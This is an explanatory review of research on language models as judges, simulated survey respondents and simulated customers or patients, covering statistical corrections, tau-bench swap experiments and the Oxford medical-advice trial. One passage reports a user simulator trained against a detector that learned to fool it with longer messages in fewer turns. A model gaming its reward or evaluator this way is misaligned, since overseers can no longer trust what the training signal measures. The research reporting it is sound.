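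Even where the saving is small, an uncorrected judge can be worse than none, because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose testers use a judge's answers to 100 yes/no questions as the answer key, and 84 of them are right. Chatbot A gets those 84 questions right plus 4 of the other 16, and chatbot B gets the 84 right plus 10 of the other 16. When a chatbot and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer, since there are only two options. Chatbot A therefore matches the key on 96 questions (84 + 12) and chatbot B on 90 (84 + 6), so B gets the lower score although it answered more questions correctly.

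### How many people a simulation can save

The same formulas apply to simulated respondents, but the gains have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined estimates were as precise as those from at most 11,275 human decisions alone. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in effective sample size of up to 14% on two large surveys, using 100 human responses.

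Wei and Zhu applied the correction to 83 questions from two American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. Their large set was a census survey of more than three million people, which recorded details such as age, education and income but not answers to those questions. For average answers, the best language models increased the effective sample size by under 3%, equivalent to about 100 extra interviews in an opinion survey of 3,544 people. Ordinary statistical models trained on human answers increased it by 7% to 12%, but they need earlier answers to learn from, which a new question doesn't have. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted people's answers about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 human answers, so a language model may be most useful when a question is new.

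Hullman and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the difficulty of predicting people's answers from anything else known about them. They also object that by the time researchers have enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably, those answers may already settle the question. The extra precision is more likely to be worth the effort when each participant is expensive and a small improvement matters, as in some health studies.

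Wang and colleagues proposed a test for digital twins called *statistical substitutability*. Twins pass if combining their corrected answers with a smaller human sample gives a valid estimate at least as precise as the one the full human study would have given. To pass in an experiment, the twins must predict who answers higher or lower than other people in the same condition, and reproducing the average difference between conditions doesn't help.

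Wang and colleagues measured this ability in 12 experiments with Toubia's digital twins. The median correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, within the same condition, was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, giving 100 people the precision of about 107. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people's answers, the effect was fairly similar among people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94), but the correlation was only 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins got the direction of the effect wrong. We can therefore learn little from a successful replication about how many participants the twins could save.

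Wang and colleagues also considered a study that recruits only 90% of its planned participants. For the twins to make up the missing 10%, the correlation must be above about 0.32 (a squared correlation above 0.1). None of the 12 experiments reached that level. When they hid a tenth of the human answers, 500 times for each experiment, the twins never made up the loss at the studies' actual sizes.

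The twins' profiles may have contained little that was relevant to these experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party views them, where a person's party is directly relevant. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of the six models, at 0.222. The largest reduction in variance was only 6.9%, even with a weight calculated from the full human sample. A real study would have to estimate the weight from fewer human answers, and when Wang and colleagues did so, the correction often made the results less precise.

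Because models predict some answers better than others, a survey could save money by putting the questions the model predicts poorly to more people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy doesn't show which questions those are. For instance, the models that answered yes to every noodle promotion were right for roughly 95% of shoppers but would contribute nothing to the correction. The survey firm also has to divide its budget among questions before it has any human answers to the new ones.

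### How the assumptions fail

The correction is valid only under certain assumptions:

- The calibration sample represents the population that the estimate is about.
- The same model, with the same prompt, produces the answers in both sets, and nobody has trained the model on the calibration sample.
- People have supplied the outcome that the researcher wants to know.
- The calibration sample is large enough to estimate the model's error.

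The company in the example would break the first assumption if its 100 calibration chats came from a period when users asked easier questions. Suppose reviewers would pass only 40% of the new chats, while the judge still passes 97% of good chats and 44% of bad ones. The judge would pass 65% of the new chats, and subtracting the old 12 points would give 53%, which is 13 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer, 40%, because it only requires the judge's error rates on good and bad chats to stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also presents a correction that works despite such shifts, under an assumption about the judge. A company that expects its users to change may therefore prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, even though it is less precise.

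People who respond to a survey may differ from those who don't. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated surveys in which the chance of responding depended on the answer a person would have given. Even with a more elaborate correction for missing responses, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Tigre and Souto also distinguish between simulating the wrong people and giving the right people the wrong answers. Reweighting can fix a simulated panel that has too many young city dwellers, but only human answers can correct a model that exaggerates how keen they are to buy a product.

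A correction for the whole population can also worsen the estimates for some groups. Tigre and Souto cite a result from Krsteski and colleagues in which such a correction reduced the error for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. A researcher who wants to report on women separately needs enough women in the calibration sample to estimate the model's error for them.

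Changing the judge's model or prompt also makes an old correction invalid. If an update makes the judge stricter, so that it passes 72% of chats when people would pass 68%, subtracting the old 12 points gives 60%, which is too low. The company can calculate a new correction without collecting more human ratings, by running the updated judge on the same 100 chats and comparing its verdicts with the ratings it already has. If the chatbot itself changes, people have to rate a fresh sample, because the judge's errors on the new chats may differ.

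Researchers who choose a prompt using the calibration sample will underestimate the error, because the best prompt matches that sample partly by luck. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt on separate data and counting any human answers used for this as part of the study's cost.

A small calibration sample can be misleading when failures are rare. If people would fail 2% of chats, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing no failures. The company would then have no information about how often the judge misses a failure.

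The correction is the human average minus the model's, so it can't be calculated if nobody has measured the outcome in people. For example, ratings of how clear a chatbot's advice was can't correct a simulated estimate of how many users followed it. Borrowing a correction from another group means assuming that the model makes the same errors for both groups. Wang and colleagues took corrections from participants in the study of Democrats and Republicans and applied them to simulated answers for Toubia's participants, who had never answered those questions. The corrections moved the results closer to the original study's human figures in 17 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, and further away in the other. But the two groups may really differ, so no one can tell which of the corrected results are accurate without answers from Toubia's participants.

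## Customer-service experiments that replace people with simulated users

When a simulated user holds a conversation, researchers need to know whether the whole exchange, and the verdict on the system being tested, would have been different with people. Correcting separate answers, as in a survey, isn't enough. A *swap experiment* tests for such differences by keeping the task and the system fixed and replacing human participants with simulated ones. Two teams published swap experiments in early 2026, both using tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

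### How tau-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at an online shop and an airline. The agent under test is a language model with tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders, and a written policy on what it may do. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

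In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard has the right size and backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The conversation runs roughly like this:

1. The customer writes in, and the agent confirms who they are and finds the order.
2. The customer explains the two exchanges, either together or one at a time.
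3. The agent searches the stock and reports what is available, and the customer decides.
4. The agent asks for confirmation and changes the order.
5. The customer ends the conversation.

A program then compares the final database with the one correct result for the task. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer had to obtain, such as the size of a refund. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The agent can therefore score 0 if the simulated customer leaves out the fallback.

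Simulated customers make it easy to repeat a task, so Yao and colleagues also proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 41% chance of succeeding in all of four attempts (0.8⁴).

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. These faults make absolute scores unreliable, but they matter less in a swap experiment because people and simulators face the same tasks.

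### Changing only the simulated customer

Before recruiting anyone, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. GPT-4o was the agent on all 115 retail tasks, and each of four models played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points. A developer who switched from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 as the customer between two tests could mistake the 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

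The problem persists with newer models. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) paired the same agent, GPT-5.5, with seven simulators on 375 tasks from later versions of the benchmark. The agent's average success ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, although one simulator, GPT-5.4-mini, accounts for half of that range.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulators had followed their instructions. In 24.4% of the runs where the agent succeeded, the simulated customer had broken at least one instruction, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. Giving information early changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but in successful runs it saved the agent about one tool call, so the agent got full credit for an easier task. The simulated customer strayed from its goal much less often, but this lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points.

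Jain and Sandhu acknowledge that a simulated user can follow instructions without behaving like a person. A real customer may well open with a name and phone number. Researchers would have to run the test with people in the customer's role to find out how often this happens and whether it matters.

### People in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks for their human study, three at each of six success rates (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%). The rates came from five runs of every task in which GPT-4o played both agent and customer.

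Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. The Americans were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. Participants elsewhere were aged 18 to 34. Each person chatted by text with the same GPT-4o agent and did four tasks, two from harder levels and two from easier ones. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that people would behave as themselves.

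The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. On the same 18 tasks, it had succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers, a figure fixed by how the researchers chose the tasks. The two averages are close only because larger errors at different levels of difficulty partly cancel out.

To count those errors, Seshadri and colleagues adapted *expected calibration error*, which normally measures how well a forecaster's probabilities match what happens:

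error = sum over levels of [share of human conversations × |success with people − success with simulator|]

On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, a gap of 21 points. About a sixth of the human conversations were on these tasks, so this gap adds about 3.5 points to the total. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, which adds another 5.1 points. The total over all six levels of success with the simulator was 15.1 points, and a perfect simulator would score zero.

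### Dialect and age

The simulator was a much better guide to some groups than to others.

| Group | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
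| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. A company that relied on the 50% success rate from simulated users would estimate the first group's average almost exactly but overestimate the second's by nearly 11 points.

The difference between the dialects remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, though the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item. But participants reported their own dialect, and the groups also differed in race, so the study can't show that wording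 caused the gap. Success did not differ significantly between countries.

Giving the simulator a persona or asking it to be less polite did not reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. The equivalent prompt for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points, and the one for Nigeria made almost no difference. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points.

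The agent also failed for different reasons with people than with simulated customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of failures and the customer for 40.0%. With people, the agent was responsible for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put too much effort into fixing the agent's own mistakes and too little into helping it handle confused customers.

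### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues covered more tasks and many more simulators, but only American participants. The 451 participants worked in three separate groups, and each group did all 165 retail and airline tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent. The human participants also filled in a survey after each conversation.

The *User-Sim Index* is the plain average of six scores out of 100. The table compares the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with how closely the three groups of people matched one another.

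| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging and expressions of certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
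| Outcome calibration | The agent's success on easier and harder tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index** | **Average of the six** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

For the first four parts, Zhou and colleagues count features of the messages and compare each simulated rate with the human one:

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Outcome calibration is 100 minus a calibration error like the one above, expressed in points.

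Style and ratings account for about two thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall, while outcome calibration accounts for only 4%. A simulator can therefore score low on the index without giving a misleading success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9, but its calibration error was 8.6 points, almost as low as the 8.1 between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues recommend that anyone who needs only a success rate look at outcome calibration separately.

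### How simulated customers behave

The largest gap was in style. 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one product-return task, a person answered the agent's request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish the task, and the simulator took three.

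Simulators also put more information in each message. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifiers (such as email addresses and long order numbers) per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 human and 1,856 simulated conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts.

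Simulated customers expressed either uncertainty or certainty more often than people did. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B instead expressed certainty in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people.

The last gap is in how people and simulators react when the agent makes a mistake. People became curt or accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulators tended to politely suggest something else. GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. However, these counts come from matching words across the whole conversation, so the changes may not have followed a mistake by the agent.

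A simulated customer may reach a similar outcome to a real one while making different choices. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a digital twin of each person repeat the task. The twins closely matched people's decisions about whether to buy (an F1 score of 0.9) and took a similar number of turns, but only about 2% chose the same product as their human counterpart.

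### Ratings from simulated customers

Many tests also have the simulator rate the agent. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings of conversations with those of the people who had taken part in them. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task.

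Sun and colleagues' digital twins, by contrast, rated their satisfaction lower than the human shoppers rated theirs. The two studies used different models and questions, and GPT-5.1 judged someone else's conversation while the twins judged their own. A developer therefore can't assume that simulated ratings are too high and subtract a fixed amount.

The tau-bench score also isn't a reliable measure of customer satisfaction. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of these people may have been wrong, since they couldn't see the final database. In other cases, the benchmark may have rejected a good solution because it accepts only one.

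### Too easy or too hard?

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. But Seshadri and colleagues found that the simulator made the hardest tasks look harder than they were.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. On average, Seshadri's simulated customers were also too easy: the agent succeeded 50% of the time with them, compared with 45.2% with Americans. The underestimate on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the researchers sorted them. A task entered the lowest level only if all five simulated runs had failed, so the agent's success rate with people could only be the same or higher. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), and would probably score above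 zero in another five runs with the same simulator. Zhou and colleagues defined difficulty by the agent's average success across all the simulators, which makes the sorting much less sensitive to chance.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole 30.8 points. A single model may misread an instruction the same way on every run, whereas different people make different mistakes. The simulated customer was at fault in 40% of the failed simulations that Seshadri and colleagues examined, so repeated misreading is a plausible cause.

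The studies also differed in their human participants. Zhou and colleagues used an LLM judge to remove conversations in which people had played their part badly, which probably raised the success rate with human users. Without that filter, their simulated users might have looked even easier to serve than people. The studies used agents of different strength as well, and a capable agent may benefit more from a customer who supplies every detail.

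### The case for keeping simulators

Both teams support the continued use of simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators remain valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. They propose that developers first compare many agents using simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. Developers would then report whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and, where possible, checking the results against a diverse group of people.

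This division of labour is sensible if simulators rank agents correctly. The swap experiments can't establish that, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues also tried five simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators kept roughly the same order on the index. That shows the index is fairly stable, but not that the simulators would rank agents as people do.

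The first attempt to improve simulated users through prompting, as an alternative to human checks, made them worse overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but its rate of hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

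### Stronger models and models trained as users

More capable models do not reliably make better simulated customers. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the small Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5. Scores tended to rise with general ability only within the GPT family. Jain and Sandhu found something similar when they measured how well models followed instructions. Gemma-31B, an open model, followed all of them in 84.5% of runs, compared with 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost ten times as much to run.

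Another approach is to train a model to predict the user's messages in a conversation, rather than the assistant's replies. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8B this way and found that it behaved more like real users than assistants told to play them did. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that assistants scored substantially lower with this more realistic simulation.

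But a lower success rate for the agent doesn't prove that the simulated users are realistic. On tau-bench, the four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested all brought the agent's success below its level with human users, but they scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index. Zhou and colleagues blame weak instruction-following. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

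The best evidence for training simulators on human messages comes from using them to train assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with an ordinary model role-playing a user won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. In automated tests, a larger simulator trained on real messages produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not. The advantage was greatest for open-ended work such as creative writing, and absent for maths and coding.

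Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix the weak instruction-following. They started with a model trained on users' messages and rewarded it for covering the whole task and for fooling a detector that tells real users from simulated ones. They had to retrain the detector every 25 steps because the simulator learned to fool a fixed one within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, which did little to make it more human-like.

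The finished model, UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time. A valid conversation covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. The best earlier simulator, made by Suh and colleagues, reached 14.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on task, but a detector classified it as human in only 10.2% of conversations. These are large gains, but requiring only one of three detectors is a lenient standard, and the tasks came from general chatbot conversations. UserLM-2.0 still needs a swap experiment to show whether it predicts how agents perform with people.

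### Planting faults to test the scores

Scores such as the User-Sim Index are useful only if they fall when a simulator gets worse. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with the method other researchers use to expose the biases of LLM judges. The researchers took real sessions in which people had worked with an agent to make things such as apps and documents. A simulator replayed each session from a profile of the original user, once normally and once with a planted fault.

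The simulated user could fail in ten ways. It might favour one agent, stay dissatisfied whatever the agent did, approve broken work, stop too soon or state every requirement at the start. It might also pursue a different goal, drop the original constraints, change its writing style, switch language or debug the agent's code.

The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one score in a suite of tests reliably fell. Of three earlier suites, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. All three missed favouritism towards one agent, which can directly change which agent wins a comparison. Some scores rose when a fault was present. When every simulated user in a group approved broken work, the best of VISTA's measures gave the normal group the higher score only about 1% of the time.

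Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built a suite that detected all ten faults. They had chosen the faults themselves, which makes this less impressive, and some detections were slight. In individual conversations, its best score for spotting early stopping rated the normal version higher only 56% of the time. The shortened conversations tended to do better on its measures of group behaviour. The normal simulator talked for longer than real users did, so cutting it off made the length more realistic by offsetting that error.

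Detecting a fault on average is also much easier than removing individual faulty conversations. For five faults that affect individual conversations, using the suite's best score to filter out 95% of the faulty ones would also discard 90% of the normal simulated ones.

Finally, the researchers used their suite to score six simulators on 351 real sessions. The first score measures whether the simulated users' reactions rank nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions do. The second compares the simulated users' behaviour as a group with that of real users, and the third checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, constraints and manner. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three.

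| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained as a user | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

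The simulators that best resembled real users did not rank the agents most accurately. SimulatorArena's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the ranking from real users, meaning the two agreed on the order of about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. The Sonnet 5 simulator had a tau of 0.44, or about 26 pairs. Both figures may be too high, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, and any quirk in its labels would affect both rankings.

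A believable simulated user can still distort a ranking of agents, as one pair of conversations shows. The simulated user asked for a YouTube channel with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images, while the other supplied only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

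## The Oxford trial of people and simulated users seeking medical advice

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. A trial led from the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), measured whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a set of symptoms. The researchers then put a language model in the participants' place to see whether a simulation would have given the same results. The tau-bench experiments made a similar comparison between people and simulated users on shopping and travel tasks.

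### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed which of five options was right for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

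Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults took part online for £2.25 each. The researchers assigned them at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant completed at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

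The researchers asked participants which service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. The second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list. The researchers also put both questions directly to the three models, along with the full text of each scenario.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right service (%) |
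|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| People using one of these models | At most 34.5 | At most 44.2 |
| Control group | 47 | Not significantly different from people using the models |

People who used a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, who looked for information in their usual way and named one in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. Chatbot users were also no better at choosing a service. Across all four groups, 43.0% of the choices were right, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

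The scoring probably exaggerates the drop from 95% to under 35%, because it did not penalise wrong guesses, so a longer list of conditions was more likely to include a right one. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a chatbot asked for all the relevant conditions is likely to list more. The choice of service matters more for safety, and the drop on that measure was much smaller, partly because the models weren't very good at it themselves. Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people who used it.

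### Where the conversations lost information

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they named one about 69% of the time, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points in conversation and by another 34 between the chatbot's suggestions and the participant's answer.

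To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, some in reply to the model's questions and others unprompted. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

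The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. One model gave a participant in the UK both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency. However, only the participant told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of a bleed, so the difference in advice may not have been arbitrary. Still, a doctor would have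 asked the other participant how the headache started.

The chatbots seldom asked questions like that. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 12 of the trial's conversations on a scale that medical schools use to assess applicants. The chatbots were polite but poor at structuring a conversation, which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. One participant asked how urgent the problem was, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't find any relevant information. The participant asked again and got much the same reply. The experts rated only the longest conversations from two scenarios, so such breakdowns may have been rarer in the trial's other conversations.

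The second loss happened when participants chose which of the chatbot's suggestions to include in their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random.

The task may explain part of this loss. A participant who copied down every suggestion would have got credit in about 69% of cases, but people may have written down only the condition they found most convincing, which isn't quite the same as failing to understand the advice. This doesn't explain why participants also chose services poorly, because everyone had to pick exactly one.

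### GPT-4o in the participants' place

In the simulations, GPT-4o played the participant in all 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and advising model. It received the same scenario and two questions as the human participants, and talked to the advising model until it answered them. Bean and colleagues prompted it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short, and not invent symptoms. They had registered their plan for the human study in advance but added the simulations later to help explain the results.

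The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%, both well above the human figures. The models on their own chose the right service 56.3% of the time on average, so adding a simulated patient barely changed the result, whereas adding a person lowered it by at least 12 points. A developer who saw only the simulation would have concluded that the conversation did not make the choice of service worse.

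The simulated participants also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right service in either all ten conversations or none. Ten different people would rarely all be right or all be wrong about a case that 43% of people get right. The researchers in effect asked one simulated person the same question ten times, so the 300 conversations contain little more information about how users differ than 30 would.

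### What a slope near zero means

A simulation that makes chatbots look too good could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are likely to go wrong. Bean and colleagues tested this by plotting each scenario's human accuracy against its simulated accuracy and fitting a straight line:

human accuracy = constant + slope × simulated accuracy

They fitted a separate line for each advising model and each question. The table shows the slopes with their confidence intervals.

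| Advising model | Right service | Relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

With a slope of 0.33, the line predicts that people will do 33 percentage points better on a scenario that the simulated participants always get right than on one that they always get wrong, whereas a slope of −0.01 predicts that they will do one point worse, which is practically no difference.

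Suppose a company has time to improve its chatbot on three of ten scenarios and picks the three where simulated users most often miss the condition. If the slope is zero, on average real users do just as badly on the other seven, so the company's choice is no better than picking three at random. The company would also have no warning that most people get a scenario wrong if every simulated user gets it right.

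The results for the choice of service are better than they look, because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, which would give even a useful simulator a slope well below 1. If people chose the right service 60% of the time in scenarios where the simulator always did, and 30% of the time where it never did, the slope would be only 0.3, but the simulator would still separate easier scenarios from harder ones. The slopes for GPT-4o and Llama 3 are about 0.3, although the interval for Llama 3 extends to zero.

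Ten scenarios are too few to establish Bean and colleagues' conclusion that there was no relationship at all for relevant conditions. The interval for Command R+ runs from −0.52 to 0.50, so the simulated results could be moderately helpful for predicting human results or negatively related to them. The three lines also share the same scenarios and the same simulated participant, so they aren't three independent tests. A developer still has no grounds for relying on the simulation, because there is no evidence that it predicts human failures.

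Exam questions were no better at predicting how people did when they used the models. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and the models' scores on these were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

### Acted scenarios and one simple prompt

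StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), a commentary on the trial, stresses that the participants were pretending to be patients. They were not in pain or frightened, and they had little reason to persist with an unhelpful chatbot. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the urgency and stress of a real illness to limit the risk to participants.

It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A real patient has more at stake and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after a meal. But the participants had all the relevant facts in writing and could have pasted them into the chat, which no real patient can do. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that users left out context and asked leading questions, both of which also caused problems in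 the Oxford trial.

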